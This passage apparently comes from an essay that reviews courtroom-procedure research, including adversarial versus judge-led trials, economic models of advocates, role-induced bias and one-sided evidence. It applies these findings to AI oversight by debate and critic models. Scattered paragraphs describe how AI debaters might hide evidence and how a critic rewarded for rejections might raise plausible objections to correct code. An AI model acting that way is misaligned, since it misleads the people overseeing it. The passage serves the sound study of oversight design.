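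Later studies make the preference look less universal. Sevier cites a comparison by Anderson and Otto in which Americans preferred the adversarial system, Dutch participants preferred the judge-led system, and each group thought the system it preferred was fairer. Sevier also cites Austin and Tobiasen, who found that judge-led procedures seem just as fair if people believe officials apply them reasonably. The early samples were also narrow. Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994) point out that the Americans were mostly of European descent and that the comparison countries were all in Western Europe. Familiarity may well explain the Dutch result, though it can't explain why French and German students chose a foreign procedure.

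### Questions of truth go to the neutral investigator

In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker recommended neutral investigation for disputes about truth and opposing advocates for conflicts of interest. They called neutral investigation an autocratic procedure, in which the decision-maker has both process control and decision control. For the rare disputes that mix questions of truth with conflicting interests, they proposed two stages, one for the facts and one for the just outcome, each with its own procedure.

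Thibaut and Walker were responding to a debate about a "science court" that would settle factual questions behind public policy. Supporters disagreed about whether it should hold administrative or adversarial hearings. President Ford's administration set up a task force, but the proposed test case never took place. Thibaut and Walker thought that scientific questions belonged with an administrative body. They classed all lawsuits and criminal trials as conflicts of interest, even disputes over who committed a crime, which is a question of fact.

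Thibaut and Walker's case for the neutral investigator is mainly that someone who controls the whole inquiry can follow a single search strategy. This makes relevant information easier to find and keep track of, and reduces the risk of missing the answer when only a few attempts are possible. The parties, however, know their own circumstances and can describe them "with full particularities and contexts", though with some bias. Thibaut and Walker accepted that bias in lawsuits because, in their view, the facts found there generally stop mattering once the court has divided the money or settled the punishment, whereas scientific findings go on guiding what people do.

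A code change is more like science than a lawsuit in that respect, since the company will run the program after the review is over. The theory's weak point is its reliance on a single strategy. If a neutral investigator starts with the wrong hypothesis, nobody else has a reason to propose another, which was Fuller's worry. When they were losing, the group's own students also searched harder than neutral investigators did. The 1978 theory gives a reason to prefer a single evaluator for questions of fact, but it does not show that a single evaluator finds more of the faults.

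### What people think each procedure is good at

*The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) tested whether the public links the two procedures to truth and justice in the same way. In the first of its two studies, which covered civil and criminal disputes, people thought the adversarial system produced less truth than the judge-led system but more justice. The second study varied the outcome of the case. Ratings of the adversarial system's truth and justice depended heavily on the outcome, while ratings of the judge-led system did not change. This dependence makes people's ratings of the adversarial system's accuracy a poor guide to whether it finds the truth.

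The 2020 article adapts a case from this earlier work. Sevier recruited 198 Americans online and had them read about a woman who sued a drug company after its antibiotic apparently made her violently ill. Half read that each side would call its own witnesses and cross-examine the other side's. The rest read that the judge would call and question everyone, and that the parties could ask only minor questions of clarification. The participants then answered several questions on each topic, on scales from 1 to 7, with these average results:

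| | Adversarial | Judge-led |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the truth | 4.62 | 5.13 |
| Treats people justly | 5.08 | 3.67 |
| Legitimacy of the court | 4.97 | 4.98 |

The two courts seemed equally legitimate, but for different reasons. Sevier's statistical analysis linked the judge-led court's legitimacy to truth (credible witnesses and accurate findings) and the adversarial court's to justice (control, voice and respect). The link through justice was stronger. The judge-led version was again harsher than many real ones, since German lawyers can add questions after the judge finishes. This may have exaggerated the difference in justice, which was almost three times the difference in truth.

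In another experiment, Sevier tested whether people want the procedure to match the type of dispute. The 339 participants read two versions of a case about a driver who hit a child. When the question was whether the driver had been careful enough, 67% chose the adversarial procedure. When the question was whether the defendant had been driving at all, 55% chose the judge-led one, but answers on a graded scale did not differ significantly from neutral. So the public only weakly favors a neutral investigator for questions of fact, as the 1978 theory recommends.

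People want a fair process even when the question is purely factual. In a separate experiment with 300 people, the version of the case about the driver's identity averaged 5.10 for truth and 5.12 for justice. These averages don't support Sevier's claim that people see disputes about who did it as far more concerned with truth than with justice. The identity version did score higher for truth than the version about careful driving, which averaged 4.51.

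Sevier's readers thought the judge-led court was more accurate, but the undergraduates who had been on trial thought the adversarial verdict was. In *Alternatives to Traditional Adversary Methods of Presenting Scientific Expertise*, Gertner and Sanders (2018) describe the readers' view as common, especially when experts testify. Neither opinion is evidence of which procedure is right more often, because the readers never saw a verdict and the undergraduates' ratings changed with the type of trial even though they knew the truth.

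### A satisfied judge can still be wrong

Most of the fairness benefit disappears when an AI output is being judged. The 4,000 lines of payment code have no standing in a community and no claim to be heard, so a single evaluator can reject them without a defender and there is no unfairness to the code. People can still have such a claim. If an AI system recommends refusing someone a loan, that person may want to present their own case, and a debate between two models would not give them process control.

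The judge's satisfaction still matters, because a satisfied judge may stop checking. A judge reading a debate about the payment code is more like an observer at the espionage trial than like the accused. Adding a second lawyer was enough to make observers more satisfied, and the second debater is the equivalent in a debate. The judge may therefore feel that both sides had a proper hearing even if the debaters are copies of one model and both miss the double charge.

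The prediction for AI critics is that adding an opponent will make judges more satisfied with the process, and probably more confident in the verdict, even when it doesn't make them more accurate. Researchers can test this by comparing judges' stated confidence with their accuracy on questions with known answers.

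## Hidden facts: economic models and the experiments that tested them

The North Carolina experimenters gave students a reason to win and watched how they searched. In the 1990s, economists asked why an organisation that wants the truth would pay somebody to argue for one side, and they answered with small mathematical models of rewards, search costs and concealment. The models give different results about which procedure is more accurate, mostly because they make different assumptions about who knows what at the start. Researchers have since tested some of the models in the laboratory, including one in which a party knows a fact that would lose them the case.

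### Why one investigator stops halfway

The best-known model is in *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999). *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993), a lecture on how governments divide up their work, contains an early version, illustrated with energy policy. A government can move towards nuclear power, move towards coal, or keep its present mix. There may be a piece of evidence for nuclear and another for coal. If only one turns up, the government follows it. If both turn up, they cancel out and the government keeps its present mix, as it does when neither turns up.

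The government wants someone to look for both pieces, but it can't easily write a contract that pays for evidence, because it can't describe good evidence in advance. It can only pay based on its final decision. Clients often pay lawyers this way, for winning and for the damages awarded, regardless of the quality of the argument.

Suppose each search costs the investigator $10 of effort and succeeds 60% of the time, and a single investigator gets a bonus whenever the government changes its policy. If the investigator looks only for evidence in favour of nuclear, the policy changes 60% of the time. If the investigator looks in both directions, the policy changes only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time. Both searches succeed 36% of the time, and both fail 16% of the time. The second search therefore costs another $10 and makes the bonus less likely, and a bigger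 bonus only increases the loss. Paying the investigator when the government keeps the present mix doesn't help either, because the investigator can get that result without searching.

Now suppose the government hires two people, and pays one only if it chooses nuclear and the other only if it chooses coal. The nuclear advocate wins by finding evidence when the coal advocate finds none, which happens 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time. A bonus of $41.67 is then worth $10 on average, which just covers the $10 cost of searching. In Tirole's notation, with search cost K and chance of success x, the bonus is K/[x(1−x)]. The government pays $20 on average for $20 worth of searching, and it hears about both sides.

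When each search succeeds less than half the time, one investigator can be enough but is expensive. The figures below apply Tirole's formulas to two success rates.

| | Each search succeeds 30% of the time | Each search succeeds 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a policy change after one search | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of a policy change after both searches | 42% | 48% |
| Bonus that makes one investigator search both ways | $83.33 | No bonus is large enough |
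| Average cost of one investigator who does so | $35 | Not possible |
| Bonus for each of two advocates | $47.62 | $41.67 |
| Average cost of two advocates | $20 | $20 |

In this argument, the single investigator stops looking because the next thing they find might undo the last one. This differs from Fuller's argument because the investigator is unbiased and hasn't made up their mind too early.

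### When the evidence itself can earn the reward

That argument depends on the government being unable to pay for evidence. Tirole says that if it could, it would only have to promise one investigator K/x for each piece ($16.67 in the example), and that investigator would do as well as two advocates. Tirole also admits to overstating the difficulty of rewarding evidence, because people close to a decision remember who made a good case, and officials' careers therefore depend partly on the quality of their evidence.

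This condition divides AI oversight cases quite sharply. A critic of the payment code can attach a test that makes the program charge a customer twice, and the company can reward the test. It could reward a single evaluator in the same way, so the economic model gives no reason to add an opponent. If the output is a report that may have misread its sources, there is often no test to run, so the company can reward only the judge's verdict. The 2018 debate proposal also rewards AI models based on the judge's verdict. But there may still be a case for advocates even when information can be rewarded directly. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends the economic model to contracts that depend on the information provided, and finds that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones.

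The model has also assumed so far that people hand over whatever they find. If a single investigator can hide evidence, one who finds both pieces can hide one and collect the bonus for the other. Tirole points out that this has the odd benefit of making the second search worthwhile again. If each search has a 60% chance of success, searching both ways now earns the bonus 84% of the time, compared with 60% for searching one way. The government gets more effort, but whenever the evidence conflicts, it sees only one side and changes a policy it should have kept.

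Advocates who hide evidence have the opposite effect. The coal advocate may find the evidence for nuclear and hide it, while the nuclear advocate finds nothing. The government then keeps its present mix even though the coal advocate knows a good reason to change it. Tirole calls this "excessive balancing". A company that uses two debaters may make the same kind of error, holding back sound code for more checks because neither debater presented the case for releasing it.

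The timing of the search also matters. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, noticed that advocates in government often take turns, with spending ministries asking for money before the finance ministry looks for reasons to cut. Their model splits the search into two periods. If both advocates search throughout and the evidence for nuclear turns up early, the coal advocate can at best restore the present mix. To keep the coal advocate working, the government has to pay for keeping the present mix too, so it sometimes pays advocates who did nothing.

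If the coal advocate starts only after the nuclear advocate has finished, the government can base the coal advocate's reward on what the nuclear advocate found. It pays the coal advocate for restoring the present mix when there is evidence for nuclear, and for a move to coal when there isn't. This removes the overpayment, but either the decision takes longer or each side gets less time to search. An AI critic normally works in this order because it reads a finished output, so its designers can reward it for changing the opinion the judge formed from that output.

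### The two most extreme facts, or the average

Even if both sides search for evidence, the judge still has to reach a conclusion from what they present. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) treats this as a statistical problem. A court that relies on advocates builds its estimate from the most favourable piece of evidence each side produces, while an investigator takes the average of a sample. The parties know more about their own case, but the investigator is neutral, and neither method gives the better estimate in every situation.

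An example from outside their model shows how that is possible. Suppose ten facts each suggest a figure for the damages, and both advocates have seen all ten. One advocate presents the highest figure and the other the lowest, and the judge takes the midpoint. The investigator averages all ten.

If the ten figures are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the midpoint of the highest and lowest has a variance of about 0.0038 and the average of all ten has a variance of about 0.0083. These correspond to typical errors of 0.06 and 0.09. The judge who hears two extremists does better with only two of the ten facts because the range has fixed limits. The highest fact usually lies near 1 and the lowest near 0, so together they locate the centre well.

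If the figures instead follow a bell-shaped curve with the same overall spread, the variance of the average is still 0.0083, but that of the midpoint rises to about 0.0155. A bell curve has no upper or lower limit, so the most extreme fact is sometimes far from the rest and shifts the midpoint. Lopsided evidence is worse for the midpoint. If small figures are common and large ones rare, as in an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the midpoint of ten facts averages about 1.5. A judge who knew the distribution could correct for this, but judges seldom know it.

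So two advocates are a good source of estimates when something limits how far each can go. A debater who may only quote from a document is limited in this way, at least roughly, but one who may invent an authority is not.

*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) summarises a more optimistic model, which Froeb and Kobayashi published in 1996. The model builds on Milgrom and Roberts (1986), who showed that sufficiently opposed parties can lead even a naive judge to the right decision. In the model, the truth the jury must find is a coin's chance of landing heads. The plaintiff flips the coin and shows the jury only heads, the defendant flips it and shows only tails, and every flip costs the same. The jury starts with a bias and naively treats this evidence as a random sample, but Froeb and Kobayashi found that it still estimates the chance of heads correctly.

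Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and both sides flip it forty times. The plaintiff shows thirty heads, the defendant shows ten tails, and a jury that simply counts them estimates the chance of heads at 75%. Two sides with the same stake and the same costs flip equally often in such a contest. If the jury starts out biased, as if it had already seen ten heads, the plaintiff saves the expense of finding ten heads and the final count is the same.

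Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino, in a 2000 reply, considered a different kind of bias, in which the jury gives one side's evidence too much weight. If the jury counts every head twice, for example, thirty heads and ten tails look like sixty and ten. The jury then estimates 86%, and neither side gains by correcting it. Farmer and Pecorino concluded that advocates can even make a jury's bias worse. Fuller's remedy may therefore work on a judge who starts with a leaning but fail on one who finds everything the favoured side says more convincing.

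The optimistic result also depends on both sides searching equally hard, but among the North Carolina students, the advocates who were losing searched harder.

### The price of a contest

Two people who each gain by outdoing the other may spend far more than the answer is worth. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) models a lawsuit as a contest for a fixed prize and places procedures on a scale according to how much weight the court gives to evidence that the judge obtains. As that weight rises, an extra hour of a lawyer's work has less influence on the outcome, and both sides spend less. Parisi adds that a judge who helps gather the evidence can tell the lawyers early that a point no longer matters, whereas lawyers preparing for a single big trial collect everything that might matter.

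Economists tested this idea on 234 students in Lausanne. One student played a doctor, who could pay for careful treatment to reduce the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. An injured patient sued for 100 units of play money. Both sides chose how much to spend on the case, and neither got the money back. The side that spent more won, except that the party in the right (a careful doctor, or the patient of a careless one) had a head start, which represented the judge's own investigation. The head start was 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the judge-led one.

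Rational players would have spent an average of 40 units each in the adversarial version and 15 in the judge-led one, but the students spent 53.1 and 40.6. The judge-led version reduced spending by only half as much as the theory predicted, because the students kept spending when the head start had made it mostly pointless. When students first had a chance to settle and failed, the averages rose to 74.6 and 50.9. Some of that increase may reflect who ended up in court, since tougher bargainers were probably less likely to settle.

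The adversarial procedure was more expensive, but it had the advantage that more cases settled, 51% compared with 43.5% under the judge-led procedure. Doctors tended to take more care under the judge-led procedure, though the difference was not statistically significant once the economists accounted for the cost of care.

The party in the right won more often in the judge-led version too, but that is little evidence of accuracy. The rules represented the judge as a number that always gave this party a head start, whereas a real judge who investigates will sometimes give it to the wrong party.

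This problem is easier to control with AI, where the resource being used is computation. Litigants choose how much they spend, but a company can end the race between its AI debaters by capping the number of turns they get and the length of their reasoning.

### An objection that nobody answers

Frankel complained that the techniques for exposing a liar also make an honest witness look shifty. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) modeled how this affects a court's error rate. In their model, a party presents a piece of evidence, and the court can't tell whether the party is hiding a second piece. The opponent then asks questions meant to suggest that it is. The questions expose some parties who are hiding evidence but also cast suspicion on some who aren't, and no list of questions separates the two groups perfectly.

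Surprisingly, skilful cross-examination leaves the number of errors unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred plaintiffs have evidence good enough to win, but thirty of them ought to lose. Without cross-examination, the court finds for all of them and makes thirty errors. With it, the opponent wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail, but the court will rule against those who fail only if at least half of them deserve to lose. If the questions expose twenty of the thirty, the opponent can therefore make twenty honest plaintiffs fail as well. The court then wrongly favours ten plaintiffs and wrongly rejects twenty, so it still makes thirty errors.

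Cross-examination also makes the evidence worse. Plaintiffs who expect to be cross-examined have less to gain from investigating, because they win less often even with good evidence. Their opponents also investigate less, because they can attack the plaintiff's evidence instead of finding their own. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that cross-examination without safeguards makes decisions worse overall.

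The safeguard they mean is redirect examination, in which the witness's own lawyer asks further questions to repair the damage. That lawyer can ask the question that would let the witness explain, which a cross-examiner knows to avoid. If redirect lets twelve of the twenty honest plaintiffs and five of the twenty dishonest ones win after all, the court's errors fall from thirty to twenty-three. Fluet and Lanzi find that, for any given body of evidence, cross-examination and redirect together give the lowest error rate possible in their model. But the plaintiff still has less reason to gather evidence, so the overall effect can be good or bad.

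Questions from the court can serve the same purpose as redirect. Fluet and Lanzi mention a proposal for sexual assault hearings at American colleges, under which the accused would submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would choose the ones most likely to clarify the case.

A critic whose objections go straight to the judge is doing cross-examination without redirect. If it is rewarded for getting outputs rejected, it has an incentive to raise plausible objections to correct code, up to the point where the judge stops believing it. On this model, a company should let the writer of the code reply, or let the judge investigate the objection, before counting the critic as an improvement. The result doesn't apply to a critic with no stake in the verdict, because it depends entirely on the cross-examiner wanting to win.

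### What silence can tell a judge

Hyun Song Shin, then an economist at Oxford, made a stronger claim for advocates than anyone above. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two interested parties. The second makes better decisions, even if the first is on average as well informed as the parties. Shin says this is because the adversarial procedure makes good use of the burden of proof, the rule about who loses if nobody proves anything.

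In a simplified example, a builder and a customer disagree about whether the builder finished a job, and the two stories are equally likely. If the job is finished, the builder can prove it 90% of the time. If it isn't, the customer can prove that only 30% of the time. Neither can forge evidence. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds proof 60% of the time, the average of the two, and otherwise has to guess, so 80% of the decisions are right.

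An arbitrator who listens to the parties can rule against the builder unless the builder proves the job is finished. If the job is unfinished, the builder has no proof and the decision is always right. If it is finished, the decision is right 90% of the time. Overall accuracy is 95%, even though the parties know no more on average than the arbitrator did. The extra accuracy comes from the builder's silence, which is strong evidence that the job is unfinished because a builder who had finished would nearly always have proof.

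If the builder and the customer could each find proof 60% of the time, silence would reveal nothing and both procedures would be right 80% of the time. So in this version, advocates help when one of them is known to be better informed. In a working paper with the same title, Shin (1996) makes the related point that a party's information brings increasing returns, while the arbitrator's does not.

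Other economists changed the assumptions and got more mixed results. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, Kim (2014) models people who choose how much effort to put into learning the facts. Advocates put in more effort, but which procedure is more accurate depends on the circumstances.

Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, model two parties who both know the true damages. Testifying has a fixed cost, plus a cost that grows with the size of any exaggeration. Under the adversarial procedure, the parties decide for themselves whether to testify, and at most one does. Neither testifies if the truth is close to what the arbiter already expects. Otherwise, the party whom the truth favours testifies and exaggerates, and the arbiter, who knows how much exaggeration to expect, subtracts it. Under the inquisitorial procedure,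 the arbiter chooses whom to hear. This works better when errors matter very little, because the arbiter can hear nobody, and when they matter a great deal, because the arbiter can always hear someone. The adversarial procedure can do better in intermediate cases.

The judges in these models are all very good at reasoning about other people's motives. They know what an honest party would have shown them and how much a dishonest one exaggerates. Experiments can test whether real judges reason this well.

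### Mr. Right and Mr. Wrong

Block and colleagues (2000) designed an experiment in which a referee had to decide a dispute and one party wanted to hide a discrediting fact. They called that party, who deserved to lose, Mr. Wrong, and the party who deserved to win Mr. Right. In the adversarial version, the two parties had complete control over developing and presenting the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the judge-led version, the referee controlled all of this, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result.

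Block and colleagues also varied what Mr. Right knew. When only Mr. Wrong knew the discrediting fact, the judge-led procedure brought it out more effectively than the adversarial one and led to more accurate decisions. When Mr. Right had a clue to what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

The *Cluney v. Borak* crash illustrates a likely reason. Suppose Borak was reading a map when she pulled out, and only she knows it. Cluney's lawyer plans to ask about the stop sign and has no reason to mention maps, and Borak's lawyer won't bring it up. A judge who asks Borak to describe the whole journey in her own words might hear about it. But if Cluney's lawyer has seen a police photograph of an open map on Borak's passenger seat, the lawyer knows what to ask and wants the answer badly enough to keep asking until Borak gives it. A neutral judge who hasn't noticed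 the photograph will probably move on.

The result also bears on the disagreement between Brett, who trusted an active judge to find what the parties leave out, and Freedman, who doubted it. Each was right under different conditions. The judge does better than the opponent unless the opponent has a lead, in which case the opponent does better.

The experiment used pure versions of both procedures, which probably affects the condition with the clue more. In a German civil court, Cluney's lawyer could point out the photograph to the judge and suggest the question. A judge-led procedure that let the parties pass on their leads might well have done as well as the adversarial one. The experiment cannot show whether the advantage came from Mr. Right's clue alone or from giving the clue to someone who wanted to win.

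Sometimes the fact never came out, and the referee had to decide anyway. Shin's theory applies directly here, because the referee can ask who would have spoken up if they had been in the right. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000), which used part of the same data, found that the referees did not reason this way. In Block and Parker's 2004 version of the analysis, judge-led decisions were more accurate than adversarial ones when the fact stayed hidden, contrary to Shin's prediction.

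Referees who heard two advocates were also more inclined to split the money equally. This agrees with Dewatripont and Tirole's model, which links advocates to middling outcomes and a single investigator to extreme ones. If Mr. Right deserves all of the money, an equal split gives half of it to Mr. Wrong. When both sides argue articulately but neither presents the decisive fact, people seem to conclude that each side has some merit, when they should have inferred more from the absence of proof.

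This counts against relying on Shin's result for AI oversight, at least with human judges. In principle, a judge could become suspicious when the model defending the payment code offers no test of the retry function, but the referees in the experiment missed similar clues. An explicit rule about the burden of proof, such as "reject the change unless someone shows that a dropped connection cannot cause a double charge", would be safer than relying on the judge to draw the right inference from missing evidence.

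The experiment with the clue gives the most specific prediction about AI critics, which is that a critic helps when it has some lead on the hidden flaw. A lead might be a log with two payments for one order, a record of the same model's past mistakes, or a tool that the judge doesn't have. Two copies of a model that read the same 4,000 lines are in the position of Mr. Right without the clue, so a single evaluator who asks open questions should do at least as well. To test the prediction fairly, researchers would have to give the lead to a single evaluator in some trials and to a critic in others. Otherwise they could mistake the value of the lead for the value of the argument.

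## How partisan roles, early theories and one-sided evidence distort judgement

The advocates in the economists' models know exactly what they have found and choose how much to reveal. Real people who take a side tend to start believing it, so asking them for their honest opinion afterwards may not help. Neutral investigators, meanwhile, need some idea of what happened before they know where to look, and that idea can be wrong.

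### Four offenders, scored for two sides

American courts ask forensic psychologists and psychiatrists how likely a sexually violent offender is to reoffend. Their professional ethics require them to be impartial, but the prosecution's experts might still rate the risk higher than the defence's experts do. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that records of real cases can't explain such a pattern, because they are not experiments. Lawyers may simply hire experts who already lean their way.

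The psychologist Daniel Murrie and his colleagues avoided this problem by assigning experts to sides themselves. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* describes how they offered experienced experts a free two-day workshop on the tests used for these offenders. In return, the 118 who attended agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large number of files. When they returned some weeks later, each met a real lawyer, and half left believing they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence. All received the same four files.

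In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), 108 experts scored each offender on two standard risk scales. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. Two experts normally score the same offender within a few points of each other, but the gaps between opposing experts were often larger. Not every expert was biased. The bias was much greater on the more subjective scale, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*.

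Nobody had asked these experts to argue for anything. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being hired by one side makes experts feel part of a team, and that tunnel vision then leads them to focus on evidence that favours that side. The difference between the scales suggests that leaving less room for interpretation would partly remedy this. An AI critic that has to answer "can a dropped connection cause a double charge?" has less room to slant its answer than one that rates the code's quality out of ten.

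### Forty minutes as counsel

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, measured how quickly an assigned role biases judgement. In six classes at two leading American law schools, 391 students held mock Supreme Court arguments in groups of three. The case was real and involved two portfolio managers who had traded on inside information passed to them through a chain of people. One student argued for the government, one for a portfolio manager named Newman, and one played a justice. The students then predicted anonymously which side would win.

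Half of the government's lawyers predicted a win for the government, compared with 40% of the justices and 20% of Newman's lawyers. The Supreme Court never took the case, so nobody knows which prediction was right. But the students got their roles at random and were all predicting the same event, so a systematic difference between the two sides means at least one side was wrong.

In five of the classes, the students had known their role for 40 minutes at most. In the sixth they had known it for five days, and the gap between the two sides was almost the same. Spamann also cites an earlier study of student advocates who had typically spent more than 30 hours on a case and showed a similar bias. So most of the effect seems to come from taking the role at all. A gap of 30 percentage points could still mean that 70% of the students were unbiased. The students argued the case before predicting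 the result, whereas lawyers usually have to advise a client before they argue.

In two of the classes, half the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but the reminder clearly did not eliminate the gap.

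Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, suggest that the bias can arise without a desire to win, because people make sense of conflicting evidence by building the most coherent story they can. As they come to favour one story, they give more weight to the evidence for it and less to the evidence against it, which is known as a coherence shift. This would explain why the bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have a motive to slant their view. The review article *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that an adversarial role distorts people's beliefs and judgements as well as their interpretation of the evidence.

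If AI models behave the same way, a company shouldn't ask a critic to attack the payment code and then ask it for a neutral verdict in the same conversation. It would be safer to ask a fresh copy that has never argued for either side.

### A slant that passes to the witness

Damaska warned that an advocate's bias can also spread to witnesses who rehearse with a lawyer. He accepted that every interview does some damage to a witness's memory, but thought a less one-sided interview does less.

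Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, tested this with a filmed fight, much like the experiment Damaska had proposed. Psychology students watched the film, and other students interviewed them, playing lawyers who were either neutral or represented one of the parties. The witnesses testified a week after seeing the fight. In both studies, with 52 and 51 witnesses, those who had talked to a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client.

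The effect depended on the lawyer's personality. Partisan lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of how readily someone manipulates other people, often ended up with testimony that hurt their own client. But when testimony was slanted, it swayed people who heard only the witnesses and knew nothing about the interviews, affecting both their impression of the facts and their view of who was responsible. Sheppard and Vidmar expected trained lawyers to have a stronger effect than students, though they admitted that real courts may have safeguards their simulation lacked.

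This kind of distortion is harder to discount than an open argument. In the North Carolina experiment on bias, the judges could see that a speaker was sitting at the prosecution's table, but a witness or a psychologist with a risk score doesn't look like a member of either team. An AI critic can cause the same problem by summarising an error log for the judge. The summary looks like evidence but may be part of the critic's argument, so the judge should see the log itself.

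### The judge who has read the file

An investigating judge has no client but still needs a theory. The judge needs the case file to question witnesses, and the file also suggests a hypothesis. Damaska pointed out that this influences which questions the judge asks as well as which answers the judge believes. He thought that judges' awareness of this danger reduces it somewhat. He also noted that some European lawyers consider the position of a judge who must conduct the questioning "psychologically unbearable".

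Rassin, who studies Dutch criminal judges, divides confirmation bias into selecting evidence that confirms guilt and relying too much on that evidence. A judge who only listens can still make the second mistake, while one who investigates can make both. Skewed selection is harder to correct later because if the judge never asks a question, nobody else hears the answer.

Schünemann and Bandilla (1989), in *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, discuss simulated trials in Germany and the United States that looked for these effects. "Perseverance" is the tendency to hold on to a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. Some simulations examined the effect of an incriminating statement after cross-examination had shown it to be wrong or useless. Others examined how knowing the investigators' file affects decisions at trial. The results generally favoured a judge who actively runs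 the trial but knows nothing about the case beforehand. Neither country uses that arrangement, since German judges read the file and American judges mostly leave the questioning to the lawyers.

Schünemann and Bandilla therefore blamed the file rather than the questioning. But their ideal judge would lack the knowledge that Damaska thought necessary for asking good questions, and Frankel had complained of the same ignorance from his own experience as a judge.

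More recent experiments support the worry about files, though less directly. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022) surveys this research and describes people as reasoning in both directions, from the evidence to a provisional story and from the story back to the evidence. This can make them partisan while they sincerely believe they are impartial. Clearly irrelevant personal characteristics of the defendant strongly influenced real judges who worked through the complete materials of a fictitious case. Judges also find it hard to ignore inadmissible evidence once they have seen it, despite their legal training. However, these experiments did not compare judges who investigate with judges who only listen, so they can't show how much harm the investigating role does by itself.

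A company could set up something like Schünemann and Bandilla's arrangement more easily with AI than a court can with people. One copy of a model could read the whole history of the payment code and write the questions, and a fresh copy could judge the answers without seeing that history. This would protect the verdict from the first copy's theory, but any question the first copy missed would still go unasked.

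### Hearing only one side

A judge may hear only one account of the evidence, no matter who gathers it. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) studied how people judge a case when they know they have heard only one side. In one of the cases, a shop manager told a union representative, David Thornton, to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. Thornton refused, the police took him away in handcuffs, and he sued for false arrest. His side argued that the shop had allowed such conversations for years and only wanted to intimidate him. The shop argued that the union contract gave it the right to stop the conversations.

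In the first experiment, 137 students read the background to six cases like this one. Some also read both sides' arguments, some read one side's, and some read neither. They all predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff after reading both sides. The arguments added no facts to the background, so a student who had read one side's could have worked out most of the other's.

Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5 and those who read both predicted 11.3. The gap between the one-sided groups grew when 203 other students watched videos of actors delivering longer arguments for two of the cases. These students predicted an average of 12.6 votes for the plaintiff after hearing only the plaintiff's side, 7.7 after hearing only the defendant's and 9.9 after hearing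 both.

The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. Those who had read only one side gave slightly narrower ranges than those who had read both (10.4 votes wide compared with 11.1), although they knew less and should have given wider ones. Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments were off by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for those who had read both sides. Students who had read only the defendant's arguments did as well as those who had read both. One-sided evidence therefore made estimates somewhat less accurate without making the students less confident.

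This result complicates the prediction from the fairness experiments that an opponent will probably make judges more confident. People may prefer a hearing with two sides and still feel less sure of the answer, because a single account is more coherent than two that conflict. Yet in a later experiment, 60% of the students asked said they would be more confident if they had seen both sides.

In that later experiment, a simple question also reduced the bias. Before predicting the votes, half of the students rated whether the missing side's arguments were likely to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The predictions of students who had read opposite sides differed by 7.1 votes without this question and by 2.7 with it. On average, the students who were asked rated the missing side as only slightly weaker, so the others probably erred more by not thinking about it than by underestimating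 it.

The instructions had already told every student repeatedly that the jurors knew more than the students did, which helped about as little as Spamann's reminder. A specific task seems to work better. In an experiment Spamann cites, Babcock and colleagues eliminated the bias of people playing litigants by having them write down the weaknesses of their own case. Before deciding, a judge who receives a critic's report on the payment code could likewise rate how strong a defence of the code might be. Doing so matters most in close cases, since Brenner and colleagues found the largest bias when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments.

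### Two paid experts and a maths problem

Defenders of competition can reply that these distortions matter less if each side has a rival and the judge hears both. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested this with 324 students and maths problems from a college entrance test. Each problem had two possible answers. The experimenters showed the correct one to two students, the "experts", who each told the others which answer to choose. One expert earned 50 cents for every student who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for every student who answered incorrectly. The students knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which expert shared theirs.

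In other versions, the experimenters fined experts for lying, or corrected false statements before the students saw them. They also let some experts exchange up to three rounds of reasons, which the students then read. The table below shows changes in percentage points, with experts compared to those in plain competition in the middle column and students compared to others who worked alone in the last.

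| Added to the competition | Change in experts telling the truth | Change in students answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | +14 (not significant) |
| $1 fine for any lie | +41 | +51 |
| $15 fine for any lie | +44 | +56 |
| 50% chance of correcting lies | No reliable change | +23 |
| The same, with a $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Exchange of reasons, free of charge | No reliable change | +44 |

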